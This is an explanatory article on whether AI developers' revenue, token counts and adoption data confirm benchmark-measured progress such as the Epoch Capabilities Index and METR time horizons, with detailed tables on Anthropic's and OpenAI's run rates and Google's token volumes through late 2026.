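# Revenue, usage and adoption data as checks on measured AI progress

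## What does it mean to check a benchmark trend against economic data?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, such as a few hundred mathematics problems or a batch of faults to repair in real software. Benchmark scores have risen quickly since 2023, and they supply most of the evidence for the claim that AI systems are improving fast. Over the same years AI became a large business, which provides other evidence. Developers report revenue and count the text that their models process. Some publish records of the tasks customers give the models, and surveys ask firms and workers whether they use AI. Hardly anyone collects these figures to measure capability, which makes them attractive as a check on benchmarks but also hard to interpret, because a firm can spend more on AI for reasons unrelated to better models.

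### Why fixed tests run out

Once a model answers nearly every question on a fixed test correctly, the test can no longer measure further improvement, and researchers call it saturated. According to *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tests usually take one to three years to saturate.

Benchmarks become less sensitive to progress as their questions become easy for models, and this is hard to avoid. Suppose a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If θ rises from equal to b to one unit above it, the model's chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to 73%. The same gain starting from four units above b raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that is hard to distinguish from luck on a test of a few hundred questions.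 Test designers can spread their questions over a wide range of difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that this leaves few questions at any one level, which makes the readings noisy.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, adds that benchmark designers often pick tasks because current models struggle with them, and that no single test can compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. Two measures without a top score are meant to allow such comparisons.

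### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. When the same models have been evaluated on two benchmarks, Epoch AI uses their results to determine which benchmark is harder. With enough of these overlaps, it can put models from 2023 and 2026 on the same scale. A model gets a higher ECI by doing better on harder benchmarks.

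Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the mathematics for a similar index of maths questions. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)), where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and the slope a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the values that best reproduce the right and wrong answers.

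Adding ten to every θ and every b leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every θ and b while halving every a. The benchmark results therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so Epoch AI has to choose both. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Epoch calls a lone ECI value "an abstract number" and translates it into expected scores on particular benchmarks, which helps the reader but still describes only test performance. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a model with ability 1.8 is not necessarily twice as able as one with 0.9. The index also doesn't show whether the step from 155 to 160 matters more to an employer than the step from 125 to 130.

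The frontier (the best score by any model released up to a given date) has moved as follows.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | |

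The values to June 2026 come from a table by Epoch AI, and the last value comes from Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch refits the index from time to time, and other editions give 125.8 for early 2024, 154.7 for the end of 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. In 2026 it also changed the index's statistical model to get better-justified error estimates (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Lee puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The October standings in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) have it at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two points correspond to almost two months of frontier progress, so gaps of that size are not meaningful.

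Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year since September 2024. (A line from o1-mini in that month to Claude Fable 5 gives nearly 15.) Models that do not write out reasoning before they answer improved by 6 points a year. But a single score doesn't show how models differ across skills. On Lee's sub-scores, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167, and a company choosing a coding tool would care only about the software engineering scores.

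### METR's time horizon

METR measures models in a unit that exists outside any test, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages their successful times. It runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

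The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

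*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) rounds METR's time horizons to 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After revising its task suite in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a more cautious estimate for the revised series of tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every three and a half months or slightly longer.

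Time horizons have no upper limit, but METR can measure them only as far as its tasks allow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but within weeks METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

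Beyond that point people extrapolate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double nearly three times a year, or grow sevenfold. This estimate converts one benchmark measure into another and isn't based on new measurements of long tasks.

### Has the pace itself changed?

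Epoch tested this in April 2026 using four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's maths index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It fitted eight curves to each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It then withheld the later data and scored each curve on how well it predicted the following six months.

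In three of the series, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which write text while working out an answer) and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch did not give an exact rate. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained for such tightly constrained conditions or because it had only about a year of data from before the break. The most important caveat here, which Epoch itself raises, is that the three accelerating series rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones.

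A newer claim concerns a later speed-up at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When models from all developers are included, the rate is 1.4 times the earlier one, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also cautioned that the index covers easily verified work and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam thinks much of the acceleration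 visible in public was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Sales data cannot confirm or refute the part of a benchmark trend that rests on unreleased models, because nobody outside the companies that built them could buy them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* illustrates the problem, though it doesn't discuss revenue. He concedes that, from public models alone, one can argue that progress stepped up once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but he says the unreleased models rule that out.

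### From capability to payment

A high benchmark score does not by itself produce revenue, even for a released model. Revenue depends on three further steps, each of which can fail: someone has to build the capability into a product, people have to use the product, and someone has to pay for that use.

High benchmark scores may not translate into useful products, because tests differ from jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored by a program. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that they leave out other agents to coordinate with, scarce resources and penalties for mistakes. METR concedes much of this, and found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success threshold, since a tool that fails half the time is a poor product whatever the length of the task. Naam puts the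 80% horizon on actual work at about nine minutes inside Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. Some of that gap comes from how task length is measured, because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the work may be far quicker. Products can also improve without a better model. Marcus credits much of the recent advance to added tools such as code interpreters.

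Whether an AI product gets used depends partly on trust and cost. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued in May 2026 that a new autonomy record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over work. Cost can also keep a real capability from being used. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, spending up to $10,000 per run. People achieve a one-percent speed-up for about $2,500, though that estimate is very uncertain. A person became the better value once the budget passed a threshold between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

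The two main measures of use are token counts and the adoption rate. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes and that developers bill for. Most of the tokens developers record come through chat products or through an API, the interface by which other software calls a model. The adoption rate is the share of firms or workers who report using AI. It doesn't measure how much they use it, so a firm where one clerk asks one question a month counts the same as a firm that runs agents (models set to carry out many-step tasks with tools) all night. Both measures can also rise while capability stays the same, through diffusion, the spread of an existing capability to new users and purposes.

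Revenue is price times quantity, so a price cut can hide growing use, and people on free plans add use without adding revenue. If a developer runs short of computing power, neither revenue nor usage includes the demand it can't serve, which economists call censored demand. Developers also often publish a run rate instead of booked revenue. A company that earns $1 billion in revenue in December has an annual run rate of $12 billion, even if it booked only $5 billion that year.

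### Three claims, and what would test them

People who cite revenue in support of AI progress may mean that AI is more useful than before, or that it is improving at the pace the benchmarks indicate, or that the pace has changed. These need very different evidence. Write C for the frontier ECI and R for revenue, and suppose

log R(t) = k + βC(t − L) + X(t),

where k is a constant, L is the delay before a better model affects sales, β is the effect of one ECI point, and X collects everything else, from prices to marketing.

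For models to become more useful, β only has to be above zero while C rises. Customers switching to a newer model and paying more for it is decent evidence of that.

Confirming the measured pace is much harder. Apart from X, revenue would have to grow by β times 14 points a year, but nobody knows β in advance because an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. Anyone can pick a β that makes two steadily rising curves match, so a real test would estimate β from one period and use it to predict revenue growth in another.

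Economic data can be used to check for a change of pace without knowing β, as long as β is constant. If C starts to climb twice as fast, the part of revenue growth that comes from capability should double after a lag of L. However, changes in a growth rate are small and noisy, and X can also produce them, for example through one large price cut or one new data centre.

A good check on a benchmark trend is a figure that would have come out differently if the trend were wrong. First, it should be independent of the benchmarks. Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weak support because both draw heavily on work that a computer can mark. Sales are more independent, but not fully, because buyers read benchmark tables, and a firm that picks the top-scoring model adds to the developer's revenue whether or not the score meant anything. Renewals after months of use are therefore stronger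 evidence than first orders.

The economic figure must also respond to changes in capability. An adoption rate is capped at 100%, like a test score, and it does not change when a firm that already uses AI gets a much better model.

Checking a change of pace requires knowing the lag L between capability and revenue at least roughly, because if L is free to vary, almost any surge in revenue can be matched to some earlier jump in capability. The lag hardly matters for a steady trend, since moving a straight line by six months shifts the ECI by seven points but doesn't change its slope.

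Finally, the figure should have few causes other than AI progress, and company totals meet this condition least well. Comparisons between models on sale in the same month at similar prices are cleaner, because the spread of AI through the economy raises demand for all of them. Such comparisons can show that buyers prefer the model with the higher score, but not how fast the whole field is moving.

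## How fast has AI developers' revenue grown, and how reliable are the figures?

Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of the money that customers pay for frontier models. In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) put the two companies' combined revenue run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August 2026. They calculate that the total grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that in 2026 it was growing at a rate of 7.5-fold a year.

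Nearly all of these figures come from announcements to investors or leaks to the press. In October 2026 Anthropic published its actual sales in a prospectus, so anyone can now check its older figures. OpenAI is still private and publishes no accounts.

### The published run rates

The table gives each company's run rate, with its source in brackets. "Company" means a statement by the company or one of its executives, "filing" means Anthropic's prospectus, and "unnamed" means a press report that relies on unnamed people. "Epoch" means a value compiled by Epoch AI from all the public sources it can find.

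| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2B (Epoch) | |
| End of 2024 | $6B (company) | $1B (company) |
| March 2025 | | $2B (unnamed) |
| May 2025 | | $3B (unnamed) |
| August 2025 | $13B (Epoch) | $5B (company) |
| End of 2025 | over $20B (company), $21.4B (unnamed) | $9B (Epoch) |
| February 2026 | over $25B (unnamed) | $14B (company) |
| March 2026 | | $19B (unnamed) |
| May 2026 | | over $47B (company) |
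| End of July 2026 | | $65B (unnamed) |
| August 2026 | over $40B (unnamed) | |
| 30 September 2026 | close to $50B (company) | $71B (filing) |
| 31 October 2026 | | $81B (filing) |
| End of November 2026 | $50B (unnamed) | |

The figures OpenAI has released come from its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. She gave those for 2024 and 2025 in a blog post, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*, and the one for September 2026 in an interview. Anthropic tended to announce a run rate when it raised money, as with the $5 billion in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* and the $14 billion and $47 billion in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Between announcements, the public had only leaks. Reuters and CNBC got figures for the spring of 2025 from sources, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI*.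 The technology news site The Information reported OpenAI's figures for the following winter, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*, and Bloomberg reported the one for August 2026, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates*.

*OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the company's revenue grew 13.8-fold a year until the end of 2023 and 3.2-fold a year after that, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 3.4 for the later rate. Epoch AI chose two growth rates over one using a criterion that accepts the more complicated curve only if it fits substantially better.

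Epoch's data ends in August 2025. Extending its trend line gives $21 billion for the end of 2025, $26 billion for the end of February 2026 and $50 billion for the end of September, all close to the figures in the table. However, OpenAI's revenue was below the line in the second quarter of 2026. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, reports that revenue rose by roughly half in the third quarter, which puts the second quarter at about $6.7 billion. That is $27 billion a year, compared with $33 billion on the line.

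OpenAI's revenue has fallen behind its earlier trend again since September. That trend would have put its run rate at $61 billion at the end of November. The actual figure was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. In October, OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, slightly more than the $68 billion the earlier trend would have produced.

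Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026. Its $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to about $131 billion. This combined total has grown since August at a rate of between 2.4-fold and 3.8-fold a year, depending on the starting day in August. Even the higher rate is below the 4.7-fold growth of 2025. You and Bye had already noted that the total nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though they warned against taking such calculations literally because the dates and amounts are so uncertain.

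### What Anthropic's filing added

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called an S-1. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. It lists revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024, $4.585 billion for 2025 and $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, which leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter. On 2 November Anthropic amended the filing to add third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

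The first version of Anthropic's S-1 filing left its run-rate revenue blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. In November, Anthropic added figures of about $71 billion for 30 September and $81 billion for 31 October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and the October figure remains the latest.

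These figures have not all been checked to the same degree. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* noted before the filing that it would contain Anthropic's first audited accounts. SEC rules require an independent auditor to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited results for the months since, so the audited revenue figures are those for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2026 quarterly figures are normally unaudited, although a company is legally liable for false statements in its prospectus. No accounting standard defines a run rate. OpenAI's $10 billion for the third quarter comes from documents that the company showed to investors.

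Most of the leaked figures for Anthropic turned out to be accurate. The company had reportedly projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, and it booked 6% more. Bloomberg's early figure for the third quarter, repeated in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was $16.8 billion, within 1% of the final number.

The year-on-year comparison hides a sharp slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth went from 132% in the first quarter to 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*. Explanations include tougher competition, price cuts and a shortage of computing power.

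Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Those customers probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On nine-month revenue of $33.24 billion, that share is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least four times Anthropic's total revenue in 2024.

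### From a run rate to a year's revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic both calculate annualized revenue by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, except that Anthropic treats subscriptions separately and multiplies a month of them by 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Using four weeks avoids distortion from months of different lengths. March has 31 days and February 28, so monthly sales times 12 would rise by 11% from February to March even if daily sales stayed the same. The Wall Street Journal describes OpenAI's measure a little differently, as revenue from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026), who notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies may scale up a quarter, a month or even a single day.

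For a company that grows steadily, the relation between the run rate and actual revenue is simple. Let R be the run rate today and G the factor by which it grows each year. Then

revenue over the past year = R × (1 − 1/G) / ln G

revenue over the next year = R × (G − 1) / ln G

As growth slows to zero, G approaches 1 and both expressions approach R. At OpenAI's 3.2-fold growth, the past year's revenue is 59% of the run rate and the next year's is 189% of it. A fast-growing company's run rate is therefore much higher than its revenue over the past year and, if growth continues, much lower than its revenue over the next year.

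Anthropic's quarterly figures show both errors. The last column below uses the filing's 2025 figures to work out the company's booked revenue for the twelve months ending with each quarter.

| 2026 | Booked in the quarter | Quarter × 4 | Run rates given at the time | Booked in the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73B | $18.9B | $14B (February), $19B (March) | about $9B |
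| Second quarter | $11.56B | $46.2B | over $47B (May) | $19.7B |
| Third quarter | $16.96B | $67.8B | $65B (end of July), $71B (30 September) | about $35B |

The third and fourth columns agree well, which is the best evidence that Anthropic's announcements and the leaks described real sales. May's $47 billion figure was more than three times February's $14 billion, but the company booked revenue at about the May rate over the whole quarter.

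The fourth and fifth columns differ widely. On 30 September the run rate was twice Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. At the end of 2025 it was $9 billion, again about twice the year's revenue of $4.6 billion. As a forecast for 2026, that $9 billion was far too low, since Anthropic booked $33 billion, more than three times as much, in the first nine months. October's run rate of $81 billion is too high as a figure for 2026. If fourth-quarter sales merely hold at the October rate, Anthropic will book about $53 billion for the year, a third less.

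Quarterly revenue averages over three months, so it is slow to show changes in growth. The 47% growth in the third quarter mostly reflects increases between May and July. The run rate rose by only 9% from the end of July to the end of September, if the leaked figure of $65 billion is right, and then by 14% in October alone. A run rate shows these changes sooner but is noisier. If it is calculated by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13, an unusual order worth $100 million adds $1.3 billion to it.

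A run rate can also overstate the coming year's revenue if customers leave or buy less. That risk is larger for Anthropic than for ordinary software companies, which mostly sell subscriptions. About $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who pay by use and only $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing an average-sized customer among those five would cut the October run rate by roughly $4 billion.

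### Full price or only a share

Many companies buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where they already have an account. The provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. Accounting rules allow the developer to record the sale in one of two ways, depending on who counts as the seller. If the developer regards itself as the seller, it books the full price as revenue and the provider's fee as an expense (gross accounting). If it regards the cloud provider as the seller, it books only the share it receives as revenue (net accounting).

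For sales through cloud providers, Anthropic uses the gross method and OpenAI uses the net method. The Decoder reported in early 2026 that Anthropic books $100 when a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud provider, while OpenAI books $20 when a customer spends the same amount on its models through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI books the full amount of its direct sales, although it passes 20% of that revenue to Microsoft. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, but the difference makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI.

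Sales through cloud marketplaces rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. These sales totaled $2.16 billion in 2025, and Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the cloud providers about $351 million in fees on them, or 16%. Subtracting those fees would lower Anthropic's 2025 revenue by 8%.

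Anthropic's fees to sales partners, mainly cloud providers, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Subtracting all such fees would lower revenue for the half-year by about 17%, but would lower growth only from fourteenfold to twelvefold or thirteenfold. The choice of method therefore affects which company appears to be ahead much more than how fast either appears to be growing. Because the two companies use different methods, Epoch's combined total adds a gross figure to a net one.

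Confusion about methods probably contributed to the largest error in the record. At the end of September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. Within weeks the Financial Times reported, from documents given to OpenAI's backers, that it was close to $50 billion, and AI-related shares fell.

Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports one of two explanations for the $20 billion difference. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that OpenAI's higher figure, $68 billion by CNBC's count, included partners' sales at full price so that investors could compare the company with Anthropic. If so, OpenAI's $68 billion was close to Anthropic's $71 billion on 30 September, with partners' sales counted at full price for both.

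In the other account, from Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, OpenAI told investors its revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied this to the $40 billion they had heard about in August. The arithmetic gives this some support, since a 70% rise to $50 billion would start from about $29 billion, which is close to OpenAI's annualized second-quarter revenue. The investors may have added the growth to a figure that already included part of it.

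In either case, OpenAI's annualized revenue, as the company counts it, cannot have been $70 billion. That rate would mean $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together. OpenAI had earned more per month than that in the spring. But outsiders could not check this until the company reported the quarter to investors in November.

### Have companies grown this fast before?

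A few American companies have grown about as fast as OpenAI, up to roughly $10 billion in annual revenue. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found four in the past fifty years that went from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion within three years, excluding growth by merger: Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the gas exporter Cheniere Energy (2015–2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna during the pandemic. Only Moderna was clearly faster than OpenAI. The search may have missed some companies, because it had no complete database to draw on and relied largely on AI models, with spot checks by hand.

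Anthropic has outpaced most of that group. It booked $386 million in 2024 and had booked $33 billion for 2026 by the end of September. The gap with software companies is even wider. Snowflake, a data company, took six quarters to go from $1 billion to $2 billion, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, and Anthropic's run rate did the same in about one. An investor at the venture firm Meritech said in 2025 that he had looked at more than 200 software companies that went public and had never seen such growth.

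There are hardly any precedents for rapid growth above $10 billion in annual revenue. Tesla and Meta took seven years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, and Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight. The fastest case the researcher found was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which took five. Anthropic's twelve-month revenue passed $10 billion in the spring of 2026. If its sales stayed at their October 2026 level, that total would reach $81 billion by October 2027.

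OpenAI's revenue is growing more slowly, but it too is ahead of a plan that the researcher doubted it could meet. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of about $30 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2028. Even if revenue doesn't grow beyond the $50 billion rate in the fourth quarter of 2026, the last three quarters of the year will total about $29 billion, before counting the first.

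The researcher found only three companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a single year after it had passed $10 billion. Nvidia did so twice. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new and better hepatitis C drug. Cheniere went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022 by selling the same natural gas at a much higher price. Revenue at both Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

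## What do token counts measure?

A token count leaves out prices, so it seems to measure use more directly than any sales figure. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), an announcement from its yearly developer conference, describes tokens as a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption, with "many representing a problem being solved".

Google publishes two series. One is the number of tokens its models process each month across all its products, and the other is the rate at which customers use its models through the API. The last column converts that rate into a monthly figure. (A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.)

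| Date | All products and APIs, per month | Customer API, per minute | Customer API, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 9.7 trillion | | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | | |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | | |
| October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion | 7 billion | 0.31 quadrillion |
| Early 2026 | | 10 billion | 0.44 quadrillion |
| April 2026 | | 16 billion | 0.70 quadrillion |
| May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 19 billion | 0.83 quadrillion |
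| July 2026 | | 22 billion | 0.96 quadrillion |
| October 2026 | | nearly 32 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |

The first two totals come from Google (2025) and the next two from The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. The API series starts with the third-quarter results in Google (2025). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, gave the next three quarterly rates in his *Q4 earnings call*, *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reprints his statement of the latest rate.

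### Tokens and the ECI

Google's total token count grew about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and about sevenfold in the following year. The ECI frontier rose by about 14 points a year through most of both periods, with no similar slowdown.

If each ECI point multiplies the number of tokens by a fixed factor, and that factor is estimated from the first year, then 14 points correspond to 50-fold growth. This gives a forecast of about 24 quadrillion tokens a month for May 2026. The actual figure was less than a seventh of that. Part of the error could come from the ECI, which rose faster during 2024, at about 19 points a year. But even with 19 points for the first year and 14 for the second, the forecast is 8.5 quadrillion, more than two and a half times the actual figure.

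Google's token count tracks model progress no better over shorter periods. It doubled between May and June 2025, when the frontier would normally have moved by little more than one point, and then rose by only a third in the four months to October. Product launches are a more likely explanation than better models. A company that adds AI to one huge product after another will see very high growth rates at first, because it starts from almost nothing. Constellation Research's *Google I/O 2025* (2025) predicted in May that the count would rise as Google rolled out AI Mode, a version of its search engine that answers in conversation.

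The number of users also grew much more slowly than the number of tokens. Google's chat app, Gemini, had over 400 million monthly users in May 2025 and 950 million in July 2026, and its daily users tripled in the year to July. By October 2026 it had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

The API series is a better measure of demand because it leaves out Google's own apps and search engine. API tokens made up about a quarter of the total in both October 2025 and May 2026, and their number more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026. As with revenue, though, the steady rise of both API token counts and the ECI is weak evidence that one drives the other.

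The API figures are also too coarse to reveal a change of pace. Because of rounding, the rise from 7 billion to 10 billion could be from about 33% to 62%. The latest increase looks like 45%, but Google's figure is 40%, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. In July, Pichai said that Google was still short of supply, so the API rate partly reflects how much computing power the company had.

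### How a count grows without more useful work

The number of tokens a developer processes is the number of tasks multiplied by the model runs per task and the tokens per run. Only the number of tasks reflects how much people wanted done, and the other two can grow even when it doesn't.

Reasoning tokens increase the number of tokens used per request. The Decoder considers them the likely main cause of the growth in Google's token count in 2025, and cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. At that ratio, moving one request in sixteen from the old model to the new one would double the total, even if people asked the same questions. Nobody outside Google knows how many requests moved.

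Reasoning helps with hard problems, but on an easy question it adds tokens without changing the answer. This makes it difficult to interpret Pichai's statement that Gemini 3 Pro had processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may have received more requests or used more tokens on each.

Longer prompts also raise token counts. A lawyer who pastes in one clause of a contract sends a few hundred tokens, while a colleague who attaches the whole contract to ask about the same clause may send tens of thousands. Chat products resend the earlier conversation to the model with every new message, so the tenth question uses more tokens than the first.

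Agents add many more tokens because they run the model repeatedly on a growing text. At each step the model reads its instructions, the question and everything it has done so far, then decides what to do next. If the text starts at s tokens and grows by g tokens per step, an agent that takes n steps reads

n × s + g × n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

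An example with invented numbers shows how much token counts can differ for the same question. A programmer wants to know why an online shop rejects postcodes that contain a space. She could paste the faulty code into a chat window, which makes a prompt of 600 tokens, and get an answer of 250 tokens. A reasoning model might generate 2,000 reasoning tokens before it answers. Or she could ask an agent with access to the shop's code. The agent starts with 4,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the question. In each of nine steps it writes 200 tokens and receives 1,800 tokens of code or test results, and in the tenth it writes the same 250-token answer.

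| | Chat model | Chat model with reasoning | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model runs | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Tokens read | 600 | 600 | 130,000 |
| Tokens written | 250 | 2,250 | 2,050 |
| Total | 850 | 2,850 | 132,050 |

The agent uses 155 times as many tokens as the plain chat model to give the same answer. About 83% of its tokens are text that the model read or wrote at an earlier step. If the agent needed twenty steps instead of ten, it would use about 464,000 tokens, or three and a half times as many.

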